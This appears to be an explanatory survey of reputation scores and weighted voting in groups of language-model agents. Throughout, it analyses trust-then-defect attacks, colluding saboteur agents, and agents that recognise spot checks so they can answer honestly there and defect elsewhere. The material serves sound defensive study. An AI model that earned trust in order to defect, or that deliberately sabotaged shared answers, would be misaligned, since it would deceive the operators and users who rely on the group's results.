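# Track-record reputation for language-model agents and trust-then-defect attacks

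## Groups of language-model agents and the records kept on them

A language-model agent is a language model set up to act or answer in its own right, with its own instructions, tools and memory. Developers often give several agents the same question and combine their answers, because if one agent makes a mistake, the others may outvote it. Some of these systems also record each agent's past results and use them to compute a track-record score. The score determines the agent's weight, which is the share of influence its next answer has on the group's answer.

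An adversary can exploit this arrangement with an agent that answers well until the group trusts it, then gives a deliberately wrong answer on an item that matters. The wrong answer is called a defection, and the whole strategy is called a trust-then-defect attack. Online auctions and file-sharing networks had to deal with both reputation records and this kind of attack 25 years ago, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

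The problem has returned because agents increasingly work with agents run by other operators. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for reputation-based voting among agents, describes a growing set of services through which agents from different providers find each other. One of them, the public standard ERC-8004, includes a registry for posting and retrieving feedback about agents. An operator who runs every agent in a group can inspect or replace a bad one, but a stranger's agent may have to be judged mostly by its past results.

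### How a group reaches one answer

The simplest method is a vote, in which each agent answers alone and the system takes the most common answer. If the task calls for a number, such as a grade for an essay, the system can average the answers instead.

Debate adds discussion before the vote. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Each agent starts by giving an answer and its reasoning. In every later round, each agent receives the question again, along with what the other agents wrote in the previous round, and gives a new answer. After a fixed number of rounds, a majority vote over the agents' last answers decides the result.

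It is unclear how much agents gain from reading one another's answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested voting and debate separately on seven language benchmarks and found that voting alone accounted for most of the gain that others had credited to debate. They explain this with a mathematical model in which an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale, meaning that a round of discussion may strengthen or weaken the belief but leaves its expected value unchanged. This result is proved only for the model, and their experiments also showed that debate does help when something biases the agents' revisions towards correction. If voting produces most of the gain, how a group counts votes deserves at least as much attention as how its members debate.

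A group can also hand the decision to a coordinating model, another language model that reads all the answers and picks or writes the final one. Zhang and colleagues divide the process into three phases (propose, debate, decide) and list the options for the last: equal votes, a judging model, votes weighted by confidence, and votes weighted by history. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison of equal votes, votes weighted by stated confidence, and votes weighted by calibrated confidence. Calibration is meant to bring stated confidence into line with actual accuracy. The calibrated vote did slightly better than the other two. Stated confidence is unreliable when an agent is hostile, though, because the agent can claim to be certain of a wrong answer.

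### Where equal votes fail

Suppose five agents answer yes-or-no questions and err independently. One is right 90 per cent of the time, and the other four are each right 60 per cent of the time. An equal vote is right about 79 per cent of the time, which is better than any of the weak agents but worse than the strong agent alone.

Hostile agents do more damage to a group than weak ones because they can agree on the same wrong answer instead of erring independently. If all votes count equally, three hostile agents in a group of five win every vote, and two may be enough when the honest agents disagree. Discussion can increase the damage, since a persuasive wrong argument may convince honest agents.

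A group of agents can use a record of past accuracy to give more weight to answers from agents that have usually been right. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) tested this on groups of five, in which two agents worked faithfully and three were instructed to inject subtle errors. Each agent's score started at 0.5 and rose or fell with its contributions. A coordinating model received the agents' answers with the scores or, for comparison, without them. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems, the scores raised accuracy from 23 to about 42 per cent for groups running on Llama 3.2, a small open model, and from 65 to 75.5 per cent for groups running on the somewhat larger Qwen2.5.

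These are sizeable gains for groups with a hostile majority, but they are less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. The model Mistral lost seven percentage points on open-ended research questions when the agents passed messages along a chain ordered by score, although the summary reports an improvement for every model on every benchmark. The setup also depends on a coordinator that the designers assume is trustworthy. The hostile agents were told to sabotage the group, without being told to earn a good score first.

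### The parts of a reputation system

A reputation system has four parts, whether it rates sellers or language models. It needs an identity that persists from one task to the next, so that a record can be attached to it. It also needs feedback on past conduct, a rule that turns the feedback into a score, and a person or program that uses the score to make a decision. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) divides the system slightly differently, into the mathematical definition of the score, the procedure that calculates it, and the channel that distributes it. The survey's measure of success is how accurately the scores predict the quality of future interactions.

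Feedback on language models is hard to get because most ordinary work, unlike a benchmark, has no answer key. Ebrahimi and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, grade the group's final answer. When the agents had talked to each other, a judge model also read the log of the discussion and estimated how much each had contributed. These estimates were hidden from the agents to keep them from tailoring their behavior to the judge. Zhang and colleagues estimate the quality of each answer without an answer key, partly from its agreement with the others and partly from a small verifying model. With either method, errors in the feedback carry over into the record. If a judge model regularly mistakes fluent wrong answers for right ones, agents that write such answers will build good records even without an attack.

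eBay, the online auction site, had the advantage that its buyers could open the parcel. Its difficulty was that they had to pay first, usually to someone they would not deal with again. Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, examined the site's data from February to June 1999. In a sample covering a thousand sellers, 89 per cent of buyer–seller pairs did business only once in those five months, so one buyer's bad experience could protect the next only if it went on a public record. Buyers left feedback on about half of all sales, and 99.1 per cent of it was positive. Even such lopsided feedback had some predictive value. The statistical model that Resnick and Zeckhauser fitted put the chance of a problem sale, one that drew a neutral or negative comment, at 1.91 per cent for a seller without any feedback and 0.18 per cent for a seller with 100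 positive ratings. Three negative ratings on top of the 100 positive ones raised it to 0.53 per cent. eBay's displayed score, positives minus negatives, came to 100 for one of these experienced sellers and 97 for the other. A buyer who looked only at that number would have taken them for near equals, although the estimated risk differed by a factor of three.

File-sharing networks had no central company to keep records of members' behaviour, and malicious members would answer almost any request with a decoy file. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed that members rate each download and that the network weight those ratings by how trusted the rater is. The network repeats this calculation to give each member a single trust value. The calculation gives special weight to a few members whom the designers trust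 in advance, such as the first to join, which makes it harder for a group to raise its trust values by having its members rate each other highly. In simulations where up to 70 per cent of members were malicious but acted independently, EigenTrust reduced bad files to around 10 per cent of downloads, most of them honest mistakes. This result assumes that the network computes the trust values correctly, and the designers acknowledge that a single colluding group with more than 40 per cent of the members could interfere with that computation.

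The same simulations show that how members use the scores matters as much as the scores themselves. In a network of twenty honest members who always downloaded from the highest-scoring source available, one member ended up serving nearly every request it could answer. Serving requests raised its score, which brought it more requests, even though the members differed little in merit. The dominant member changed from run to run. When members instead chose sources at random, with odds proportional to the scores, the load stayed close to its natural spread.

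| Part | eBay, as Resnick and Zeckhauser describe it | EigenTrust, from Kamvar and colleagues | Credibility scoring, from Ebrahimi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A registered account with a pseudonym | A username or similar identifier | An agent in the system's pool |
| Feedback | Buyer and seller rate each other +1, 0 or −1 | The downloader rates each transfer | A grade for the group's answer, shared out by contribution |
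| Score | Users who left positives minus users who left negatives | Members' ratings, weighted by the raters' own trust values | A number that starts at 0.5 and changes after each question |
| Use | Buyers can consult it before they bid | It sets the odds of serving as a source | It weights the agent's answer |

### Weak, hostile and strategic members

A group may contain three kinds of bad member, and track records work very differently against each. A weak agent honestly tries to answer correctly but often fails. A constantly hostile agent deliberately gives wrong answers from the first round. A strategic agent can answer well and chooses when to defect.

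Scores work naturally for weak agents because their past errors are a fair sample of their future ones, and a longer record gives a better estimate. Much the same is true of agents that are constantly hostile. For scoring purposes, the saboteurs in the experiment by Ebrahimi and colleagues behaved like very weak agents, so the system could lower their scores without a theory of their motives, as long as it had enough rounds and a reliable judge.

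Only a strategic agent tests the track record itself. Until it first defects, its record is the same as that of an honest agent of equal ability, so no rule based only on past results can tell the two apart. More data does not help, because the agent gains weight as it gives more good answers. If the adversary runs its agent on a stronger model than the honest agents use, the agent may well earn the highest score in the group.

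In an example from Zhang and colleagues, ten agents are asked for the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9, which is (3, −1). Seven honest agents answer correctly, and three hostile agents with high scores answer (3, 1). An equal vote, which needs no records, gets the right answer by seven to three. A vote weighted by record gets the wrong one if the hostile agents' average weight is more than seven-thirds of the honest agents' average.

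That work therefore assumes a strong adversary, which controls a fixed set of agents, can have any of them attack or hold back on any given task, and can keep them all honest for as long as it likes. The EigenTrust paper had already included somewhat similar scenarios. In one, malicious members served authentic files part of the time to win good ratings. In another, some members served only authentic files and used the standing they gained to vouch for accomplices who served only decoys. But the members who mixed good files with bad did so at a fixed rate, which makes them a weaker adversary than one that chooses when to attack.

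Resnick and Zeckhauser considered the same worry on eBay, imagining "totally strategic" sellers who are honest only when honesty pays. Using rough assumptions about how rarely buyers complained, they estimated that such a seller could cheat on half of all sales and still collect about 30 positive ratings before the first negative one. They did not see the market unravel as this calculation would suggest. They gave two possible reasons, that newcomers were treated poorly and that users were quick to add complaints against sellers who had recently received some.

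### The classic attacks

Hoffman and colleagues assume that attackers are insiders, with legitimate access to the system, and sort what they do into five classes:

- Self-promoting: attackers falsely raise their own reputation.
- Whitewashing: attackers escape the consequences of abuse by repairing their reputation, often by coming back under a new name.
- Slandering: attackers file false reports to lower the reputation of others.
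- Orchestrated: several attackers coordinate and combine the methods above.
- Denial of service: attackers stop the system from calculating or distributing scores.

Neither the survey nor Zhang and colleagues give trust-then-defect attacks their own class. The survey discusses participants who behave honestly to build a reputation and then abuse it as part of whitewashing, and calls them "traitors". Zhang and colleagues borrow the survey's classes but put the same behaviour under self-promotion and call it "on-off". An on-off attack usually alternates good behaviour with defection to keep the score acceptable, but in their version the agent switches once and then attacks on every later task. The survey's closest attack to the alternating kind is the oscillation attack, which it classes as orchestrated. Colluders split into teams, and one team misbehaves while another builds up its reputation.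 They swap roles when the misbehaving team's scores are too low to be useful.

The label matters mainly because the survey recommends different remedies for each class. For self-promotion, it recommends requiring proof that the transactions behind a rating took place and limiting how many identities one party can hold. Such proof does not stop a trust-then-defect attacker, whose good answers were real. The survey's discussion of short-term abuse offers advice that does apply to this attacker, which is to count recent bad conduct more heavily than old good conduct. However, Hoffman and colleagues point out that where false reports are possible, a score that reacts quickly to bad reports also makes it easier for malicious members to drive out honest ones.

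## How past accuracy becomes a score and a weight

A group that relies on its members' records needs one formula to turn a list of good and bad results into a score, and another to turn the score into a share of the vote. Researchers studying online trade and jury decisions developed good versions of both long before anyone applied them to language models. Each is correct only under certain conditions, most of which groups of agents can violate.

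### From results to a score

The most obvious score is the share of answers that were right. It handles short records badly, because an agent that has answered a single question correctly scores 100 per cent and ranks above an agent with 99 right answers out of 100. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula for online marketplaces that avoids this. If an agent has r good results and s bad ones, its score is

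(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

An agent without a record starts with a score of 0.5, and one good result raises the score to 0.67. Ninety-nine good results and one bad one give a score of 0.98.

The formula follows from assuming that an agent has a fixed but unknown probability of giving a good answer, and that at the start every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Each good result makes high values more plausible, and each bad result does the same for low ones. These plausibilities form a curve called a Beta distribution. The score is the average of this curve, which is also the best estimate of the chance that the next answer will be good. The curve also reflects the amount of evidence, which the score leaves out. Seven good results and one bad one give 0.8, and so do 79 good and 19 bad, although the second record is much stronger evidence.

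A partly correct result can count toward both r and s, so a half-right answer can add 0.5 to each. Jøsang and Ismail also let feedback on a valuable transaction add more than feedback on a cheap one, so that a long run of trivial sales does not dominate a seller's score.

### When behaviour changes

The plain Beta score gives an agent's first answer as much weight as its latest. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, point out that this assumes the agent can be described by one fixed probability. That assumption may be reasonable for a language-model agent on one kind of task, as long as its operator doesn't change the model, instructions or tools. It no longer holds if the operator swaps the model or the agent deliberately starts to behave differently.

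Jøsang and Ismail deal with change by adding a forgetting factor, a number from 0 to 1 usually written λ (lambda). The system multiplies the old r and s by λ before adding each new result, so a result that is n steps old has weight λ to the power n. If λ is 1, old results keep their full weight and the score is the plain Beta score. If λ is 0, only the latest result counts.

In one of their examples, a member receives 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the score rises to 0.96 and returns to 0.5 only after all 25 bad ratings. With λ at 0.9, it peaks at 0.91, falls below 0.5 at the seventh bad rating and ends at 0.14. ElSalamouny and colleagues give a shorter example with λ at 0.5. After five good results, the plain score is 0.86 and the forgetting score is 0.75. One bad result then lowers the plain score to 0.75 and the forgetting score to about 0.5, so the forgetting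 score loses everything it gained from the five good results.

This responsiveness has a drawback, because the system forgets good results as well. Even an endless run of good results cannot push r above 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 when λ is 0.9, and the highest possible score is then 11/12, or about 0.92. However long the record, the estimate ends up only about as certain as one based on ten results without forgetting. ElSalamouny and colleagues give the figure as eight in their text, but the bound they prove gives ten. They also found no sound method in the literature for choosing λ. An earlier suggestion was to set it to 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of results over which behaviour stays stable, but nobody had explained how to estimate m.

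Forgetting relies on the next answer resembling the recent ones. ElSalamouny and colleagues derived a formula for the forgetting score's error on agents that switch between hidden internal states, each with its own chance of success. One of their example agents spends long stretches in a good state, which it leaves with a probability of 1 per cent at each step, and shorter stretches in a bad state, where it fails 95 per cent of the time. They found that the error depends heavily on how stable the states are. Their agents switch by chance, at fixed rates, which is a reasonable model of a service that occasionally breaks down. But an agent that chooses when to fail, according to what is at stake, may have an excellent recent record when it defects.

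### From a score to a weight

Once each agent has a score, a weighted vote adds up the weights behind each answer and picks the answer with the larger total. A designer could simply use the score as the weight. For a question with two possible answers, though, there is a provably best choice. An agent that is right with probability p should have the weight

log(p / (1 − p))

*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) studies how people with a common goal but unequal abilities should decide together. Its result on the best decision rule holds if the two answers are equally likely beforehand and the voters err independently. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) credits the result to Nitzan and Paroush and to an earlier proof by Shapley.

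An agent that is right 95 per cent of the time is 19 times as likely to back a true answer as a false one, because 0.95/0.05 is 19. If the agents are independent, the group can multiply these ratios for everyone who backs an answer, and the answer with the larger product is more likely to be true. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so adding the weights selects the same answer. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect which answer wins, and the figures below use natural logarithms.

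An agent with an accuracy of 0.5 gets a weight of zero because it is no better than a coin toss. An accuracy below 0.5 gives a negative weight, so the agent's vote counts in favour of the other answer. Above 0.5, the weight rises slowly at first and then steeply, from 0.41 at an accuracy of 0.60 to 0.85 at 0.70, 2.20 at 0.90 and 4.60 at 0.99.

Shapley and Grofman illustrate the gain from weighting votes with five voters, two of whom are right 90 per cent of the time and three 60 per cent. With equal votes, the majority is right 87.7 per cent of the time, less often than either strong voter alone. The weighted vote is right 92.7 per cent of the time. Under it, the two strong voters decide whenever they agree, and the other three break the tie when they disagree.

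A voter's best weight depends only on that voter's own accuracy, but how much influence the weight gives also depends on the other voters' accuracies. In a group with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the best rule is to always follow the third voter. If the first voter's accuracy rises to 0.65, the best rule becomes a simple majority, even though the other two weights have not changed.

Suppose four agents have each answered eighteen yes-or-no questions. One answered all eighteen correctly, so its Beta score is 19/20, or 0.95. The other three each answered thirteen correctly, so their scores are 14/20, or 0.70. The first agent's weight is 2.94. The others have 0.85 each and 2.54 together, so the first agent outvotes all three. The table compares this with two simpler ways of counting the same votes. Its last column gives the group's accuracy, assuming that each agent's score equals its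 true accuracy, the agents err independently and a coin flip settles any tie.

| How votes count | Agent scored 0.95 | Three agents scored 0.70, together | Accuracy of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1 | 3 | 86% |
| By score | 0.95 | 2.10 | 94% |
| By log(p/(1 − p)) | 2.94 | 2.54 | 95% |

The log-odds rule is the most accurate, as the theorem guarantees, but it beats the raw scores by less than one percentage point. The two rules differ only when the three weaker agents all contradict the strong one. The strong agent is then right about 60 per cent of the time, so following it is only slightly better than following the other three. Using the raw scores therefore sacrifices very little accuracy here, and it prevents any single agent from deciding alone.

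The narrow margin also depends on the score of 0.95 being accurate. An agent whose true accuracy is 90 per cent has about a 15 per cent chance of getting eighteen questions right in a row. Its proper weight would be 2.20, which is not enough to outvote the other three. If the agent has been answering well only to gain influence, its record does not measure the accuracy that the formula requires. Forgetting limits the weights, to at most 2.40 when λ is 0.9, but does not remove this problem.

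The outcome also changes if the question has more than two possible answers. If there are four options and each agent's errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, three independent agents are unlikely to choose the same wrong option. Their agreement is therefore much stronger evidence than on a yes-or-no question, and the same calculation now favours the three agents over the one by about six to one. This result assumes that mistakes are honest, since hostile agents can easily agree on one wrong option.

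### When agents err together

Everything above assumes that agents' errors are independent. Agents that run on the same underlying model may make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data, and agents that debate read each other's answers before they vote. Their votes then carry less information than the weights imply.

In the extreme case, suppose the three agents scored 0.70 are copies that always give the same answer. Three identical votes carry no more information than one, so their combined weight should be 0.85 instead of 2.54. Suppose the fourth agent has an accuracy of 0.90 and a weight of 2.20. If the group treats the copies as independent, it will follow them whenever they disagree with the fourth agent, even though the fourth agent is right in about 79 per cent of these disagreements.

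Shapley and Grofman suggest treating voters whose judgements depend on each other as one bloc. The group first finds the best rule for deciding within the bloc, then estimates how often the bloc is right under that rule, and gives the bloc one log-odds weight. They expect this to work well as long as any dependence between blocs is small. For a group of agents, this approach would mean one weight for each underlying model instead of one for each agent.

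They also show that when voters' errors are dependent, the best rule may not be a weighted vote. In one example, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which. A unanimous vote must then be wrong, so the best rule is to follow a two-to-one majority and reject a unanimous verdict. No set of weights can produce this rule. With nine voters in three such groups, each voter right 60 per cent of the time, a simple majority is correct in 88.6 per cent of cases. If each group votes first and the majority of groups decides, the figure rises to 90.5 per cent.

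Individual scores do not show any of this. Three copies and three independent agents of equal ability will have similar scores, and the system can tell them apart only by comparing which questions they got wrong. In the example with eighteen questions, two independent agents with five errors each would share one or two of them on average, while two copies would share all five. To compare errors, the system has to give the agents the same questions and keep every result, not just a running score.

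### How the credibility score works

The score that Ebrahimi and colleagues tested on groups with a hostile majority does not estimate a probability as the Beta score does. It goes up and down with the group's success, in proportion to each agent's part in it. The procedure for each question is as follows:

1. The system takes the current scores. At the outset every agent has 0.5.
2. The agents answer the question. In some arrangements they then read each other's answers and may revise their own.
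3. The system combines the answers, giving agents with higher scores more influence.
4. A judge grades the combined answer between −1 for a misleading answer and 1 for a good one. This grade is the reward.
5. The system estimates how much each agent contributed to the combined answer.
6. It multiplies each agent's score by 1 + η × contribution × reward. The learning rate, η (eta), controls how far one question can move a score.

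Suppose η is 0.1, the reward is 1, and an agent with a score of 0.5 contributed 0.2. The multiplier is 1.02, so the agent's new score is 0.51.

Ebrahimi and colleagues combine the answers in two ways. When the agents do not talk to each other, the system represents the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers, averages the lists weighted by credibility score, and returns the agent's answer closest to that average. When the agents talk, the coordinating model decides, and no formula sets how much a score of 0.6 counts relative to one of 0.4.

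The system also has two ways of measuring contribution. The first is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. The system takes every subset of the other agents, works out the reward with and without the agent's answer, and averages the differences using fixed weights. An agent whose answers tend to improve the result has a positive value, and one whose answers tend to spoil it has a negative value. Five agents form 32 subsets, and the number doubles with each additional agent. If the agents have influenced each other, the system would also have to run a new discussion for each subset, so it uses the judge model's estimates for groups that talk.

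The printed update rule does not fit either measure well. If a saboteur spoils the answer, its Shapley value and the reward are both negative, so their product is positive and would raise the saboteur's score. The program presumably rescales the Shapley values first, since Ebrahimi and colleagues report that Shapley values and the judge's estimates led to much the same pattern of scores.

The judge's estimates are shares that add up to 1, and under the printed rule a wrong group answer would lower the score of every agent with a share above zero. But in two multiple-choice questions that the group got wrong, which the paper's appendix works through, only agents with a share above one fifth lost score. Agents with exactly one fifth kept their scores, and those with less gained. The numbers fit a rule that counts only the difference between an agent's share and an equal share, with η at about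 0.1. In one case, an agent with a share of zero rose from 0.484 to 0.494, while an agent with a share of 0.4 fell from 0.403 to 0.395. An agent can therefore gain from a wrong group answer to which it contributed nothing, whether or not its own answer was right.

The same two examples show how hard it is to assign blame. In each, one agent gave a wrong answer and held to it through every exchange, and the group eventually adopted it. The judge assigned this agent an average share both times, so its score barely changed.

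### Tests with three saboteurs out of five

In the main experiments, the five agents exchanged messages either over six random links, redrawn for each question, or along a chain ordered by credibility. The next table gives accuracy with the scores and, in brackets, the change in percentage points from the same coordinator without them. MMLU here means the mathematics and statistics questions from a multiple-choice exam for language models. The research questions have no single right answer.

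| Model and arrangement | GSM8K | MMLU | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, random links | 47.5 (+8) | 35.5 (+15) | 52 (+51) |
| Llama 3.2, chain | 43 (+20) | 44 (+16) | 84 (+20) |
| Mistral, random links | 12 (+6) | 21 (+9) | 86 (+14) |
| Mistral, chain | 13 (+11) | 32 (+6) | 77 (−7) |
| Qwen2.5, random links | 75.5 (+10.5) | 43 (+25.5) | 59 (+17) |
| Qwen2.5, chain | 60 (+10) | 52 (+10) | 90 (+5) |

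On MATH, a set of harder math problems, using the scores raised accuracy by between 5.5 and 15 points for groups running on Llama and Mistral. Mistral still solved only about one problem in ten, because reweighting its answers doesn't make the model more capable.

The scores helped in every comparison in the table except Mistral's chain on research questions. The largest gain needs some caution because it implies that the Llama group with random links got only 1 per cent of the research questions right without the scores. The same model in a chain got 64 per cent, so the coordinator without scores may have failed on those questions for some reason other than trusting the wrong agents.

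The weighting gets a cleaner test when agents answer alone and a formula combines their answers. For Llama, using the scores then raised accuracy by 3.6 points on GSM8K, 5.75 on MATH and 2 on MMLU, much less than most of the gains in the table. The group's accuracy on GSM8K was 57.6 per cent, higher than in either arrangement where the agents talked. But Llama's best results on the other two benchmarks came from groups that talked, with 40 per cent on MATH over random links and 44 per cent on MMLU in a chain.

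Ebrahimi and colleagues also compared their credibility method with a plain majority vote. The majority vote did better on GSM8K, even though three of the five voters were saboteurs. In the message logs, saboteurs sometimes changed to the right answer during the discussion. They may have been hiding their sabotage after misleading the others, or the honest agents may have persuaded them. The credibility method also misjudged who had contributed what to a long calculation, and sometimes favoured a saboteur as a result. On MMLU, the credibility method beat the majority vote. Its accuracy stayed close to 31 per cent as the number of saboteurs in the group of five rose from one to four, whereas the other methods varied more and never exceeded 24 per cent.

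The saboteurs were hostile from the start. According to the appendix, Ebrahimi and colleagues instructed them to introduce subtle inaccuracies without revealing their hostility, and the appendix describes no later change of role. The experiments therefore include no agent that earns a high score and then begins sabotage. The paper also warns that real adversaries may behave less predictably than agents with fixed instructions.

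The appendix examples suggest that such an agent would keep its influence for a long time. In those examples, an agent lost at most about 2 per cent of its score for one wrong group answer. An agent with twice the score of the others would need about 35 losses of that size to fall to their level, if their scores did not change.

### Where the feedback comes from

Every score in this section depends on someone or something judging whether an answer was good. The most reliable way to judge is to compare the answer with a known correct one, but only some tasks have one. The system can do this during ordinary work through spot checks, mixing in questions with known answers. An agent's record on spot checks predicts its other work only if the check questions resemble the rest. If an agent can recognise the checks, it can answer them honestly and defect elsewhere.

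A judge model can also score answers wrongly even when it has a correct solution to compare them with. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Ebrahimi and colleagues gave the judge a reference solution and the test functions, and asked it to decide whether the group's code worked. The judge often gave full marks to code that did not work, an error that running the tests would have avoided. In a sample of 50 problems, a single agent was right 32 per cent of the time before any discussion, while the group with credibility scores was right 16 per cent of the time when its agents were linked in a chain and 12 per cent when they were linked at random.

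A judge model's quality matters a great deal, even on simpler tasks. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 as the judge, Qwen2.5's accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 54 per cent. The weaker judge misread contributions and sometimes returned only two numbers when rating five agents. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a judge is good enough to grade the group reliably, it might be better to have it answer the question itself.

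Scoring agents by their agreement with peers requires neither an answer key nor a stronger model. It works if most agents are right and their mistakes differ. *A Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Colluding Attack Defense System* (Oikarinen and Xing, 2025) describes how it fails when malicious agents coordinate to return identical wrong results, and proposes a defence that combines credibility scores with two stages of spot checks. Copies of one model could cause the same failure without malice, since their shared errors look like independent confirmation.

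Peers can also rate each other directly. Jøsang and Ismail weight each rating by the rater's own reputation. In their calculations, fifty good ratings from someone with no record have no effect, while ratings from someone with a thousand good results count almost in full. This protects against unknown raters but not against established members who praise each other. Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built good reputations by making some honest sales and rating each other favourably.

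*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses penalties to discourage dishonest ratings among language-model agents. The system updates each agent's reputation from its results, gives recent behaviour more weight, and confiscates a deposit from agents it catches reporting falsely. The experiments measured how well the system detects attacks and how quickly it records them, but not whether the reputation scores are accurate.

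Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a score based on peer ratings in *DRF* (Dynamic Reputation Filtering). Each agent starts with a reputation of 0.5, and the other agents grade its solutions. Grades from agents with higher reputations count modestly more, so a rater at 0.9 has about 2.2 times the influence of a rater at 0.1. An agent's reputation rises if its average grade reaches a set threshold and falls otherwise. The system then picks agents for the next task by reputation and cost, with a bonus for agents it has seldom tried.

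Lou and colleagues ran all their agents on DeepSeek-R1 and used instructions to set their ability, telling 30 per cent to perform well, 30 per cent to give mostly wrong answers, and the rest to perform somewhere in between. With eighteen agents to choose from, the system solved 92.9 per cent of the HumanEval problems, against 88.3 per cent for DyLAN, an earlier system in which agents also rate each other. On logic puzzles, it scored 70.5 per cent against DyLAN's 66.2 per cent. As in the credibility experiments, the bad agents performed badly throughout, and Lou and colleagues treated malicious agents as equivalent to incompetent ones.

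Their formula for lowering a reputation subtracts an amount proportional to the grade, so the worst answers lower it least, which contradicts their statement that a worse grade leads to a larger drop. If grades run from 0 to 1, an agent that receives 0.5 for a failed answer loses 5 per cent of its reputation at their usual settings, and one that receives 0.1 loses only 1 per cent. Agents whose reputation reaches 0.9 also join every team without competing for a place. An agent with steady grades of 0.9 would reach that level after eighteen rounds, and a disastrous answer after that would barely lower its reputation.

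## Whether language models weigh each other's records without a computed score

In many groups, the system puts the other agents' earlier answers into a model's prompt, along with the new question and their new answers. The model then decides whom to believe, without a formula that turns past results into weights.

The weight given to an agent's record is much harder to predict when a model reads the record than when a formula scores it. After five right answers out of five, an agent's Beta score is only 0.86, and a designer can work out in advance how far the next mistake will lower it. A model that reads the same five answers may rely on the agent completely or hardly at all, and the designer can find out only by testing. One practical advantage of reading is that the model can try to mark the past answers itself, whereas a formula needs someone to mark them first.

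### Finding the reliable peer

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tested how well models weigh their peers' records without a computed score. In their main experiments, a model answers a multiple-choice question after seeing four named peers' answers to it and to five earlier questions. The model is not shown which of the earlier answers were right. On an earlier question about the first day of spring in the United States, Jack picks 1 April, Mary 21 April, Tony 21 May and George 21 March. The model can use this to judge George's reliability only if it knows the date itself.

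They began with a simpler version, in which one of two peers was always right and the other always wrong. They trained two small models on it by reinforcement learning, rewarding only a correct final answer. Then they swapped the peers' roles on the new question, so the peer with the perfect record gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on records should have done much worse. But when the peers showed their reasoning, accuracy fell by at most 5.4 percentage points and sometimes rose slightly. The models had learned to compare the current arguments and mostly ignored the history. They also did little checking of their own. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell from about 85 per cent to between 20 and 49 per cent.

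Epistemic Context Learning is meant to make the model use the history, by splitting the task into two steps:

1. The model sees only the history and writes a summary of how reliable each peer has been. In one version, it must also name the most trustworthy peer.
2. The model sees its summary, the new question and the peers' new answers, but no longer sees the history. It then gives its own answer.

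Zhou and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen 3-4B and Qwen 3-8B, to do this. In the version that names a peer, the model earns one reward for naming the right peer in the first step and another for a correct answer in the second. When they instead gave both rewards to a model that saw everything at once, its accuracy on maths problems fell from 73 to 62 per cent. They found that it had learned to guess the reliable peer from cues in the current answers. They did not train the larger models, which followed the two steps from instructions alone.

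The main tests used MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with up to ten options per question, and GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. In the adversarial setting, all four peers ran on the same Qwen model. The experimenters gave one peer the correct answer to every question, and it argued for that answer. The other three argued confidently for wrong answers. Each peer kept its role throughout, so no peer built a good record and then began arguing for wrong answers.

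On MMLU-Pro, most models identified the reliable peer more than 90 per cent of the time. On GPQA, the larger models did so 85 to 92.5 per cent of the time, but the two small ones only 40 to 52.5 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent. A model that grades its peers' past answers itself is worst at identifying a reliable peer in subjects it knows little about, where it most needs one.

Even the high figures come from an easy test, in which one peer is always right and the others are always wrong. The model can identify the reliable peer from a single past question that it can answer itself. Real agents differ less in accuracy. If one agent is right 90 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent, the weaker one will do at least as well over five questions about a third of the time, even with perfect grading.

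### Whether it improves the answer

The table shows MMLU-Pro results in the adversarial setting, for the version in which the model names a peer and sees the peers' new answers without their reasoning. The last column comes from a separate test in which the peer with the perfect record answers the new question incorrectly.

| Model | Names the reliable peer | Accuracy without the history | Accuracy with the history | Accuracy if the reliable peer turns |
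|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 96.7% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 86.7% | 71.1% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.3% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.9% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

Using the history helped every model in the table, though some gains were small for a test of 90 questions. On GPQA, with only 40 questions, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 87.5 to 97.5 per cent, while GPT-5-mini slipped from 87.5 to 85 per cent, a difference of one question. The benefit was also less consistent when the peers were four different models all trying to answer correctly. With those peers, Gemini 3 Flash did worse on GPQA with the history than without it. The strong peer was also Gemini 3 Flash, so that peer probably had little to add.

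Most of the models made only partial use of what they had found out. The reliable peer in the adversarial setting is always right, so a program that copied the peer named by GPT-5-mini would have scored 98.9 per cent, while GPT-5-mini itself scored 87.8 per cent. A computed score would have done better still if someone had marked the past answers. After five questions, the reliable peer's Beta score would be 0.86 and the other three peers' scores would total 0.43, so even a vote weighted by raw scores would be right every time.

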